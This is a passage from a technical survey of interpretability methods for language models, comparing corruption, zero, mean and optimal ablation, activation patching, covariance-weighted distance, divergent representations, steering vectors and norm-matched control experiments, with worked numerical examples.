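The head counts include only heads with a positive effect, measured by probability for the tasks on names and later years and by logit difference for the Python documentation task. For multiplication in GPT-J, the two corruptions gave nearly identical results, so noise doesn't always exaggerate localization. But it did produce the sharper peak in the factual task that made causal tracing well known.

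In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Name-mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated one. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" with noise. This reduced the name movers' average attention to the correct name from 0.58 to 0.26, close to the 0.21 on the other name.

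Zhang and Nanda take this as evidence that noise disrupts the heads' normal mechanism, but we'd also expect an even split if the model no longer had the information about which name was repeated. A second experiment is more convincing. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (1.04 on the normalized scale) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so the noise must also have damaged something outside those heads.

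Noise also made head 0.10 appear to hurt performance, although earlier work had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly. Its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

The comparison between noise and replacement changes both the kind of corruption and its size. Two unrelated embeddings with independent coordinates are about $\sqrt2\,\sigma\sqrt d$ apart, while the noise has a length of $3\sigma\sqrt d$, about twice as much. Related words are closer together than this estimate assumes. Replacement turns the embedding by about 90 degrees and noise by about 72, so noise preserves more of the original direction. In the name task, noise removed less of the information despite being the longer displacement. The correct answer kept a probability of 0.13 after noise and 0.03 after replacement, compared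 with 0.48 on clean prompts.

The choice of tokens to corrupt can matter as much as the method of corruption. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" and left the second "John" alone, noise and token replacement detected the same five heads by logit difference, including all three name movers. They recommend token replacement when suitable prompt pairs exist, because noise produces inputs the model never saw in training. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, so their comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods behave in current models.

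### Zero ablation removes a constant as well as information

A component's output can be written as $x = \mu + (x-\mu)$, a constant offset plus a part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this decomposition to explain why zero and mean ablation can give different results. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the part that varies. Later layers may depend on the offset even though it carries no information about the input.

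Suppose a head writes the pair $(10, v)$, where $v$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the input. Another head writes $w$, which is also $+1$ or $-1$. A unit in the next layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(10 + v + w - 7).$$

| First head's output | Displacement | Unit's value when $w=+1$ | Unit's value when $w=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, $v=+1$ | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Unchanged, $v=-1$ | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Mean, $(10, 0)$ | 1 | 4 | 2 |
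| Zero, $(0, 0)$ | 10.05 | 0 | 0 |

Mean ablation removes $v$ and leaves the effect of $w$ intact. Zero ablation switches the unit off, so the second head's information is also lost, and an experimenter would attribute that damage to the first head. About 99 per cent of zero ablation's squared displacement comes from the offset. If $v$ were always 0, the first head would carry no information, but zeroing it would still switch the unit off. Zeroing massive activations is an extreme version of this problem.

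*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not an inherently neutral value for a component. The mean is not always neutral either, because it depends on the dataset. If every prompt has a name as its answer, a head that always signals "a name comes next" has that signal in its mean, so mean ablation leaves it in place. Replacing the head's output with its average over general text would remove most of the signal.

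Averaging separately at each token position can also leak information. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its final position is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by averaging together all positions past the length of the shortest prompt.

### Zero and mean ablation in newer models

In some newer models, zero and mean ablation give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads most important for school mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, and the two methods were similarly close on other arithmetic. Removing five random heads lowered performance by about 6 points. The paper uses zero ablation throughout its main experiments, so the comparison doesn't show whether selecting heads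 with mean ablation would have given the same five.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the effects of zero and mean ablation on many grammatical tests. Their effects correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models with high correlations, the mean activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, so the two methods inserted nearly the same values. GPT-2's means were often well away from zero. The high correlations therefore reflect small means, and don't show how those models would respond to the removal of a large one.

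Zero ablation can also give odd results when experimenters remove most of a model's heads at once. When *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) zeroed every head in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model except those with relevance scores near zero, the model retained 69.9 per cent of its accuracy. Yet zeroing only the heads with near-zero scores lowered accuracy by just 5.6 per cent. The paper suggests that other heads can do the same job, or that zeroing the rest removed some interference.

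*Thinking Sparks!* nevertheless uses zero ablation for reasoning models because the versions of mean ablation it tried often failed to distinguish groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the head's complete output, including the offset.

In Gemma-2-2B, the choice of ablation value changed which head appeared to drive a feature. A May 2026 experiment used a layer 12 SAE feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The test sequences contained two random tokens A and B, a short gap, and A again. Ablating the layer 12 heads one at a time changed the feature's activation as follows.

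| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 is the source of the feature. Under mean ablation, head 2 has the largest effect, and replacing its output with the mean strengthens the feature. The feature probably depends on head 3's constant offset but hardly on how that head's output varies across inputs.

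However, the mean came from the same repeated-token sequences. If head 3 writes a similar repetition signal in all of them, the mean contains some of that signal, so mean ablation doesn't fully remove it. Averaging over ordinary text would help distinguish a constant signal from one that appears only with repetition. The two methods can agree on other features in the same layer. Ablating head 6 reduced a feature for parallel phrasing by about 30 per cent with either method. The test covered one layer of one model and didn't try activations from other prompts.

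### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion, the only one they want to measure, removes information the component carried about the input, while spoofing inserts information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the network.

For example, suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two equally likely inputs apart. If the replacement conveys no information, the classifier can give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the replacement comes from the other input, the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite. Both replacements remove all of the component's information about the actual input, so the difference in loss is due entirely to spoofing.

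Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant

$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb E\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{original}}\,\Vert\,P_{x\to c}\bigr),$$

where the average is over prompts from the task and $P_{x\to c}$ is the output distribution after the replacement. They start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average over constants, and the best constant can't be worse than that average.

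On the name task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson ablated 156 attention heads and MLPs one at a time. In the next table, the second column gives the average KL divergence over components. The third gives the optimal-ablation divergence as a percentage of each method's, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from matched donor prompts.

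| Replacement | Average KL | Optimal as a share of this method | Rank correlation with matched donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Unrelated prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched donor | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimized constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The size of the displacement could explain much of the difference in damage between using the mean and using an unrelated prompt. The squared length of the displacement is on average twice as large for the unrelated prompt, and KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to squared length for small changes, so size alone would roughly double the damage. Going by the medians, the unrelated prompt did about 1.9 times as much damage as the mean.

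The optimized constant does better than the mean even though it displaces the activation at least as far on average, so size can't explain its advantage. If the rest of the model responded linearly, the mean would be the constant that minimizes squared error in the output. The threefold difference for the median component shows that the shortest displacement isn't always the least disruptive.

In the donor row, matched donors do only slightly more damage than the optimized constant for the median component, but their average damage is more than eight times as high. A few components probably account for most of that gap.

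Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look more complete. A circuit is a set of connections that researchers propose as sufficient for a task, and they test it by ablating everything else. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, Li and Janson's search reached a KL divergence 32 per cent lower with optimized constants than with matched donors, and 62 per cent lower than with means. They acknowledge that the constants might activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, but they think this unlikely for complex tasks because keeping unused mechanisms would waste capacity. They also say that some spoofing can remain when every possible value of a component conveys something specific.

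Li and Janson then repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with an optimized constant. The probability of the answer fell from 30.6 per cent in the clean run to 12.3 per cent with noise and 8.7 per cent with the constant. Noise leaves part of the original embedding in place, while a constant removes all of it. The constant lowered the probability further even though they had trained it to help the model recover the answer.

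The constant also gave sharper localization. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token of the prompt recovered at most 42.6 per cent of the lost probability with the constant, for layers 30 to 34, and at most 20.2 per cent with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0 per cent with noise to 1.7 per cent with the constant. Training the constant to maximize recovery probably raised the peak, but that doesn't easily explain why recovery fell in the earlier groups.

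### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Researchers often compare the effects of patching and ablating a component. A large patching effect and a small ablation effect seem to show that the component is sufficient for a behaviour but not necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that the two effects depend on different quantities even in a very simple model.

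In that model, several components add fixed directions $v_i$ to the residual stream in amounts $\alpha_i$ that depend on the input. A linear readout turns the stream into a score, and the sign of the score determines the answer. Let $\beta_i$ be the change in the score when component $i$ adds one unit of $v_i$. If an experimenter patches component $i$ from a donor input $A$ into a receiver input $B$, or ablates it at $B$, the score at $B$ changes by

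$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\bigl(\alpha_i(A)-\alpha_i(B)\bigr), \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B).$$

The patching effect depends on the difference between the two inputs, while the ablation effect depends only on the component's level at the receiver, so neither effect limits the other. In the next table, $\beta_i = 1$ and the receiver's score starts at −1, so the answer flips if the score rises by more than 1. The first row is Khemais's example, and the other two apply the same formulas to different levels.

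| Level at donor | Level at receiver | Change from patching | Change from ablation | What flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | only patching |
| 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | only patching |
| −5 | −5 | 0 | +5 | only ablation |

In the first row, patching moves the activation three times as far as ablation. Both move it along $v_i$ and change the score by $|\beta_i|/\lVert v_i\rVert$ per unit of length, so their results differ only because their displacements differ in size. In the second row, ablation has no effect because there is nothing to remove at the receiver. The third row shows the constant-offset problem again, since the component is identical on both inputs but ablation still changes the answer.

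Khemais describes the first case as redundancy. Several components can each support the receiver's answer a little, so removing any one of them isn't enough to change it. With three such components, removing all three raises the score by 1.5 and flips the answer. Earlier work found that later layers can compensate for an ablated component, which also makes ablation effects look small. The theorem shows that patching and ablation can disagree even without this compensation.

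Comparing the raw effects of patching and ablation mixes a component's influence with the length of each displacement. Reporting both lengths would show whether a difference in effect could come from length alone. Dividing each effect by the length of its displacement corrects for this in a linear model, but not in a network with activation plateaus.

Khemais also tested small transformers trained to look up values in two input formats. In one transformer, patching the first MLP's output recovered a median of 1.043 times the gap between receiver and donor, and flipped the answer in 85 per cent of cases. But the network still answered 57 per cent of receiver inputs correctly after Khemais removed the relevant directions from the weights feeding that output. This fits the theorem, although it comes from a single component in one small network.

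Removing an attention head from a transformer changes the input to the MLP in the same block, and so changes the MLP's output. The simple model omits this interaction because it assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged. Khemais measured the interaction for 39 sets of ablated components. The larger it was, the less often the simple model predicted the network's answers (rank correlation −0.83). In one network, removing a single head made the network misread the first format on 93 per cent of inputs but barely affected its reading of the second. Removing the MLP in the same block as well restored its reading of the first format but made it misread the second on 98 per cent of inputs.

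## How far an intervention moves the model from activations it really produces

An activation can have an ordinary norm even if no text would produce it. The coordinates of real activations vary together, so most vectors with an ordinary norm lie far from any real activation. We may learn little about how the model processes text from its response to such a vector.

### Covariance-weighted distance

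The covariance-weighted distance, or Mahalanobis distance, measures how unusual an activation $x'$ is:

$$D(x') = \sqrt{(x'-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x'-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of real activations at the same layer. The formula measures distance in each direction in units of the standard deviation of real activations along that direction. Replacing $x'-\mu$ with the displacement $\delta$ gives the size of an intervention.

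Suppose activations have two coordinates, a mean of zero and the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 24\\ 24 & 25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5, and the two nearly always rise and fall together. The standard deviation is 7 along the diagonal $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$. The table compares two displacements from the mean.

| Displacement | Length | Standardized length | Covariance-weighted distance |
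|---|---|---|---|
| $(5, 5)$ | 7.07 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| $(5, -5)$ | 7.07 | 1.41 | 7.07 |

The resulting activations, $(5,5)$ and $(5,-5)$, have the same norm, and each coordinate is one standard deviation from its mean, so neither the norm nor per-coordinate standardization distinguishes them. The first is an ordinary activation, but the second is seven standard deviations from the mean in a direction in which real activations hardly vary.

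The size of the displacement differs from the new activation's distance from the mean. If the base activation is $(5,5)$, the displacement $(-5,-5)$ has a size of 1.01 but moves the activation to the mean, where that distance is zero.

### Where the distance misleads

A small distance doesn't guarantee a realistic activation. Normally distributed activations in $d$ dimensions typically have a distance of about $\sqrt d$. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, this is 27.7, and nearly all such activations would have distances within 2 of that value. Mean ablation inserts a vector at distance zero, closer to the mean than any activation the model is likely to produce. Covariance-matched random vectors have typical distances by construction, yet Heimersheim and Mendel found no plateau around them.

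Clustered data cause a similar problem. Suppose activations form two equally sized clusters, centred at −10 and 10 on some axis, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 10. The point 0 then has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although there are no real activations there. The point 14 has a distance of only 1.4, although it is four standard deviations from the centre of the nearest cluster. Fitting a separate mean and covariance to each cluster helps, but the researcher has to know the clusters and have enough data for each.

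The covariance is also hard to estimate in high dimensions. With $d$ or fewer activations, the estimated matrix has no inverse. With $n$ independent, normally distributed activations, the average squared distance of new activations comes out too large by a factor of

$$\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}.$$

For 4,096 dimensions, the inflation factor is 5.5 with 5,000 activations and 1.09 with 50,000. The activations used to fit the matrix don't show this inflation, so a patched activation can look unusual next to them even if it is ordinary. It needs to be compared with real activations from other texts. Researchers often add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix to stabilize the inverse, but that constant largely determines the distance along low-variance directions.

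Any cut-off is a convention. For normally distributed activations in 768 dimensions, 99 per cent have a distance below 29.4, which is only 6 per cent above the typical distance. Real activations have heavier tails, so this cut-off would reject many of them. A percentile of the distances of held-out real activations is a better choice, but it doesn't show whether the model treats activations beyond it differently.

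### Harmless and harmful divergence

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an activation divergent if an intervention has moved it outside the set the model naturally produces. The paper proves that patching individual coordinates can produce a divergent activation even when both source activations are natural. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc at distance $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes avoid the problem for every patch.

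The proof shows that some patches leave the set, but not how many. If activations are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5 per cent of random patches leave it. That percentage could be very different in thousands of dimensions.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models for three kinds of intervention: adding a mean difference, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and swapping a learned subspace between runs. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other. For all three interventions, the distance between intervened and natural activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. The measure uses straight-line distances, so a few large coordinates can dominate it.

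Divergence is harmless to a claim about some part of the network if that part computes the same output with or without it. The simplest case is a displacement $v$ that the next weight matrix maps to zero, since $W(x+v) = Wx$. The output can also stay the same if it depends only on the signs of the values in a subspace. An intervention can then combine values that never occur together naturally without changing the output, as long as no sign changes.

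Whether a divergence from the model's real activations is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A divergence that leaves the final output unchanged may still change an intermediate layer and mislead someone studying that layer.

Harmful divergence can activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. Their example is a network with four inputs and three units:

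$$\begin{aligned}u_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75x_1+0.25x_2+0.5x_4-0.5)\\ u_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.5)\\ u_3&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)\end{aligned}$$

The network chooses class A if the sum of the units is positive. The experimenter adds the difference between the class means, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to activations of class B.

| Activation | Value | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
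| Real A, first case | $(1,0,1,0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Real A, second case | $(0,1,1,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Real B, first case | $(0,0,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real B, second case | $(0,0,1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the addition | $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the addition | $(0.5,0.5,1,0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of A | $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

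The addition turns both B activations into A, as intended, but in the first case it works only through $u_3$, which is never active on real inputs. Keeping the displacement short wouldn't have prevented this, because its length of 0.87 is already shorter than the distance between real A and B activations, which is 1 to 1.41.

Grant and colleagues point out that the effect disappears if the shifted activation is projected onto the region between the real A activations, and take this to confirm that divergence caused it. However, the projection moves both shifted activations to the mean of A, which the network doesn't classify as A either, so averaging real activations can produce one that the network doesn't treat as real. The projection therefore also removes the effect in the second case, where the network used $u_1$ just as it does for a real A.

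A divergence can also stay dormant until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same addition makes the network choose class A at low values of a context variable but class C once the variable exceeds 0.75. Without the intervention, the network never chooses C at values below 1. Testing only low values would miss the change.

Grant and colleagues suggest a practical check. The experimenter finds real activations of the intended class near the modified activation, estimates the main directions in which they vary, and isolates the part of the modified activation outside those directions. The experimenter then adds this part to many real activations and classifies it as harmless if the output barely changes. The check can miss dormant effects.

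Their remedy applies to interventions that involve training, such as learning which subspace to swap. It adds a penalty that pulls the modified activation $\hat h$ towards $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, an average of natural activations that already have the intended properties:

$$\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the intervention's accuracy. On a synthetic ten-class task, training with a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99 per cent either way. The penalty also helped when Grant and colleagues learned the subspace on some classes and tested it on others.

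Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on the unfamiliar classes. But the runs cover three training objectives, so this result may partly reflect the choice of objective. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that less divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for identifying harmful cases.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library that applies some of these ideas to reward models, the networks that score responses when developers train a language model on human preferences. It computes each patched activation's covariance-weighted distance from activations on ordinary preference data. When that distance is large, the library labels the patch harmless if it changes the score only a little and pernicious if it changes the score a lot.

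That rule is a rough screen, because a hidden pathway can produce an effect of exactly the expected size, and a dormant pathway can produce no effect in the contexts tested. Estimating the covariance also takes a lot of data. Nadaf's experiments use about 695 preference pairs per model, so one activation per response would give about 1,390 vectors, fewer than the space's 4,096 dimensions. Nadaf describes the check as a partial mitigation.

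### Natural scale and the function-vector experiment

An experiment's natural scale is the length of the difference between the activations of the two real runs it compares. Computing it requires no covariance matrix. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used this scale in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* to test whether successful steering recreates an activation the model would produce by itself.

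Shih and colleagues studied function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the outputs of attention heads. For English-to-Spanish translation, a correct prompt contains ten English words with their translations, followed by a new word. A shuffled prompt contains the same words but pairs them wrongly. They found the heads whose average output on correct prompts most improved the answers to shuffled ones. They then combined these outputs into a vector and added a multiple of it at the last position of a shuffled prompt.

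If steering with a function vector recreates the natural activation, copying the activation from the correct prompt to the same place should also work, and the function vector should still work at the natural scale. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on 64 new prompts per model, using present-to-past conversion at block 7 of Qwen2.5-7B and translation at block 8 of Llama-3.1-8B. They chose these settings because steering had worked well with them on other prompts.

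The outcome was the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. They divided its increase by the increase from a reference patch, which overwrote the last position with the correct prompt's activation after every remaining block. Because this includes the final block, the reference patch reproduces the correct prompt's prediction for the first token of the answer. With this patch, both models gave the right answer on all 64 prompts, and the outcome rose by 4.41 nats (units of natural logarithm) in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama.

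The effective function vectors had lengths of 210.80 in Qwen and 20.22 in Llama, about 77 and 26 times the median natural differences of 2.74 and 0.78. The next table gives the effects as a share of the reference, with 95 per cent intervals. For the last four rows, Shih and colleagues rescaled other directions to the length of the function vector.

| Intervention at one block | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
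| Function vector, full length | 0.544 (0.384 to 0.720) | 0.824 (0.596 to 1.084) |
| Function vector, natural scale | 0.007 (0.000 to 0.016) | 0.017 (−0.002 to 0.035) |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 (0.005 to 0.023) | −0.015 (−0.041 to 0.005) |
| Prompt's own natural difference, lengthened | 0.612 (0.391 to 0.856) | −0.101 (−0.325 to 0.094) |
| Average natural difference, lengthened | 0.613 (0.332 to 0.933) | 0.085 (−0.085 to 0.244) |
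| Function vector for the other task | 0.665 (0.505 to 0.841) | −0.028 (−0.269 to 0.192) |
| Random direction | 0.175 (0.090 to 0.270) | −0.316 (−0.501 to −0.174) |

Both predictions failed. Among vectors of equal length, only the intended function vector had a clearly positive effect in Llama. In Qwen, the function vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the effect wasn't specific to the intended vector. A comparison with only a random direction would not have shown this, because the intended vector's effect (0.544) was about three times the random direction's (0.175).

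The near-zero effects at natural scale don't necessarily mean that the long vector works by a different mechanism. In Qwen, shortening the vector 77-fold reduced its effect about 75-fold, roughly in proportion. In Llama, shortening it 26-fold reduced the effect about 50-fold, so the response may steepen with length. The effects at natural scale are too uncertain to establish how the effect varies with length in either model, and tests at intermediate lengths would help.

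The factors of 77 and 26 also depend on the choice of runs. The correct and shuffled prompts contain the same words and end in the same way, and the intervention comes only a quarter of the way through each model. The last position may not yet contain much information about the task, which would explain both the tiny natural difference and the failure of the copied activation. Activations from two unrelated prompts would probably differ much more, so the same vectors would look less extreme by comparison.

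Shih and colleagues caution that the contrast in specificity may not be a general difference between Qwen and Llama, because they tested one task and one layer per model, and the task, layer and steering strength all differed between the models. The failed patch replaced only the last position at one block, so the task information could be at other positions, spread over several activations, or computed later. They call the steering vectors unnatural only in comparison with the matched difference, since they didn't estimate the full distribution of natural activations.

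Two further tests make it less likely that the vector sets up a lasting representation of the task. When Shih and colleagues subtracted the vector again at a later layer, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until block 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. When they changed which of two labels counted as correct, the steering effect didn't switch to the new correct label, so the vector doesn't act as a general signal for the right answer.

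A single local edit can work when the edited site holds the relevant information. Shih and colleagues trained a Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write down the state after each move. They changed one hidden bit of the state by adding a difference between mean activations, restricted to 16 dimensions. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases on one version of the task and 91 per cent on another. Random edits of the same rank succeeded in about 2 per cent of cases.

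A function vector in the first version reached 64.3 per cent, but its displacement was 2.19 times as long as the state edit's. The median cosine between the two displacements was 0.254, so the interventions reached similar answers by quite different displacements.

### Weighting a change by second moments

Covariance-weighted distance makes movement along high-variance directions cheap. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose nearly the opposite. They define the cost of changing $x$ to $x'$ as

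$$(x'-x)^{\mathsf T}M(x'-x), \qquad M=\mathbb E[hh^{\mathsf T}],$$

where the average is over real activations $h$. The reasoning is that steering towards one feature should disturb the others as little as possible. A displacement $\delta$ changes the component along a feature direction $f$ by $f\cdot\delta$, so the expected squared change depends on the second moments of the feature directions. Because the features are unknown, Nguyen and colleagues use the second moments of the activations instead, which gives more weight to directions that the model uses often and strongly.

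In the two-dimensional example the mean is zero, so $M$ equals $\Sigma$. The measure based on $M$ is 2,450 for the displacement $(5,5)$ and only 50 for $(5,-5)$, although the covariance-weighted distance of $(5,-5)$ is seven times larger. Moving along $(5,5)$ may replace much of what the current activation represents, even though the resulting activation is plausible. The activation reached by moving along $(5,-5)$ is implausible, but the move barely affects the direction that normally carries most of the variation.

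The steering method COAST fixes the activation's norm and its component along the steering direction, then searches for the activation with the lowest penalty. If the penalty is the same in all directions, the solution is an ordinary rotation towards the steering direction. In Qwen2.5-14B, higher penalties went with lower accuracy on six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But the data come from steering at different strengths, so the plain length of the displacement might predict accuracy just as well.

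The comparison with ordinary rotation is a better test of the weighting, and the differences are small and mixed. Averaged over steering strengths, accuracy changed by −0.25 to +0.33 percentage points in four models. Steering success rose by 0.2 to 2.1 points in three models and fell by 0.7 points in the fourth. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an imperfect search may explain the cases where COAST did worse.

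### Sharp directions

Neither weighting accounts for how later layers respond. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measure that response with the steering Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of a loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss is the negative log-probability of a token that signals the desired behaviour. Directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value are called sharp, because the slope of the loss changes quickly along them, and those with the smallest are called flat.

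Azizi and colleagues estimated the Hessian for three models, four behaviours and three layers each. The ratio of the largest to the smallest estimated eigenvalue ranged from 50 to 3,727. These ratios are rough because the smallest estimated eigenvalue depends on the number of iterations. In one case, more iterations raised the ratio from 766 to 1,488.

The 15 sharpest directions contained only 1 to 5 per cent of the steering vectors' squared length. In one Llama example, where they contained 2.6 per cent, removing that part shortened the vector by 1.3 per cent and turned it by 9 degrees. The removal also cut the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions during text generation by a factor of three to four. Two steering vectors with almost the same length and direction can therefore have very different effects.

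Azizi and colleagues also report that the sharp part alone, rescaled to the length of the whole vector, produced nearly the same divergence as the whole vector. They conclude that the sharp part accounts for essentially all of the effect, but the rescaling made it about six times longer than it is within the whole vector. The removal experiment is better evidence because it barely changes the vector's length.

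In Qwen, the 15 sharpest directions barely overlapped with the 15 directions of highest variance. The average cosine between the two subspaces was 0.077, close to the 0.055 expected for random subspaces of that size. If this holds more widely, an activation's distance from real data can't be used to tell whether the intervention has a component along a sharp direction.

The result seems to conflict with Lee and Heimersheim's finding that covariance-matched mixtures affect GPT-2 small much more than isotropic directions do. But the Qwen comparison covers only one behaviour at one layer and 15 of 3,584 dimensions, and it estimates curvature from 12 prompts. High-variance directions could still affect the output more than average without being among the 15 sharpest for one particular token.

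## Building norm-matched controls for patching and ablation experiments

A norm-matched control moves the activation as far as the real intervention, but in a different direction. If the control changes the output just as much, the size and location of the displacement are enough to explain the result. If the real intervention changes the output more, its direction matters, though one control rarely shows why. Rescaling a random vector to the same length often doesn't give an adequate control, because two displacements of equal length can turn the activation by different angles and be concentrated in very different coordinates.

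### The procedure

The same steps work for patching, ablation and steering.

1. Record the activation norm at each layer under study, separately for ordinary tokens and for tokens with extreme values, such as the first. For the same groups, record the natural differences: how far apart the two compared runs are, and how far apart runs on unrelated texts are.
2. Run the real intervention, save the changed activation and subtract the base activation. From this displacement, compute the length, the relative size, the angle and the share of the squared length that lies in outlier dimensions.
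3. Run interventions that should do nothing, such as adding a zero vector or replacing an activation with itself.
4. Draw controls of several kinds. For each prompt and position, scale the control to the length measured there in step 2.
5. Measure the controls' displacements in the same way. Reject those that miss the target length, and report how many failed.
6. Repeat at several strengths, rescaling the controls each time.
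7. Report the effect sizes, and the share of controls whose effect is at least as large as the real one.

Different methods can be compared by the length of the displacement they produce. Xenos and colleagues could set four additive steering methods to the same relative strength, but three other methods had no comparable setting because they interpolate between two activations or rotate the activation. Those three still displace the activation, so the length of their displacement can be measured too.

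Rounding can also make the measured length differ from the intended one. Many models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can only represent every fourth whole number around 1,000, so adding 1 to a coordinate of 1,000 changes nothing. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) uses 32 random controls, four interventions that should do nothing, and one control that transfers the wrong operation in each case. Its norm check is unusually strict. A control is accepted only if its norm, stored as a 16-bit number, has exactly the same bits as the real vector's norm, and otherwise the whole case is dropped. This check covers the vector before it is added, so it is still worth subtracting the stored activations before and after the intervention to measure the actual change.

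A control draw should vary in the same way as the real intervention. If a steering experiment adds one vector to 200 prompts but the control uses a new random vector for each prompt, the 200 random effects largely average out. Every control average then lands close to the same value, and almost any real vector looks exceptional. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) avoids this by keeping each of its five random vectors fixed across all prompts in a group. The main standardized effect was 4.94 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across the five vectors.

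Five draws can show that a result is stable, but they can't support a small p-value. If $b$ of $N$ control draws have an effect at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1},$$

so five draws can't give less than 0.17, and 32 can't give less than 0.03. Testing against several kinds of control raises the requirement. *SteerCheck* began with 100 draws from each of three kinds, and with a correction for three tests the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. Its threshold was 0.01, which takes at least 299 draws, so the main audit used 320.

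### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter has 200 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. At layer 12, they copy the last token's activation from the plural run into the singular run and measure how much the logit of "are" rises relative to that of "is".

Ordinary activations at this layer have a norm of 80, and activations from unrelated texts are about 60 apart. The patch has a norm of 36, which is 0.45 times the ordinary activation norm. Its component along the base activation is −8, and its perpendicular component is 35.1. Adding the patch turns the activation by 26 degrees and leaves its norm almost unchanged, at 80.1.

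A random vector of length 36 at right angles to the activation would turn it by 24 degrees and lengthen it to 87.7. To remove this difference, the experimenter keeps the part of the patch $\delta$ that lies along the base activation $x$ and randomizes the rest:

$$c = (\hat x\cdot\delta)\,\hat x + \lVert\delta_\perp\rVert\,\hat u$$

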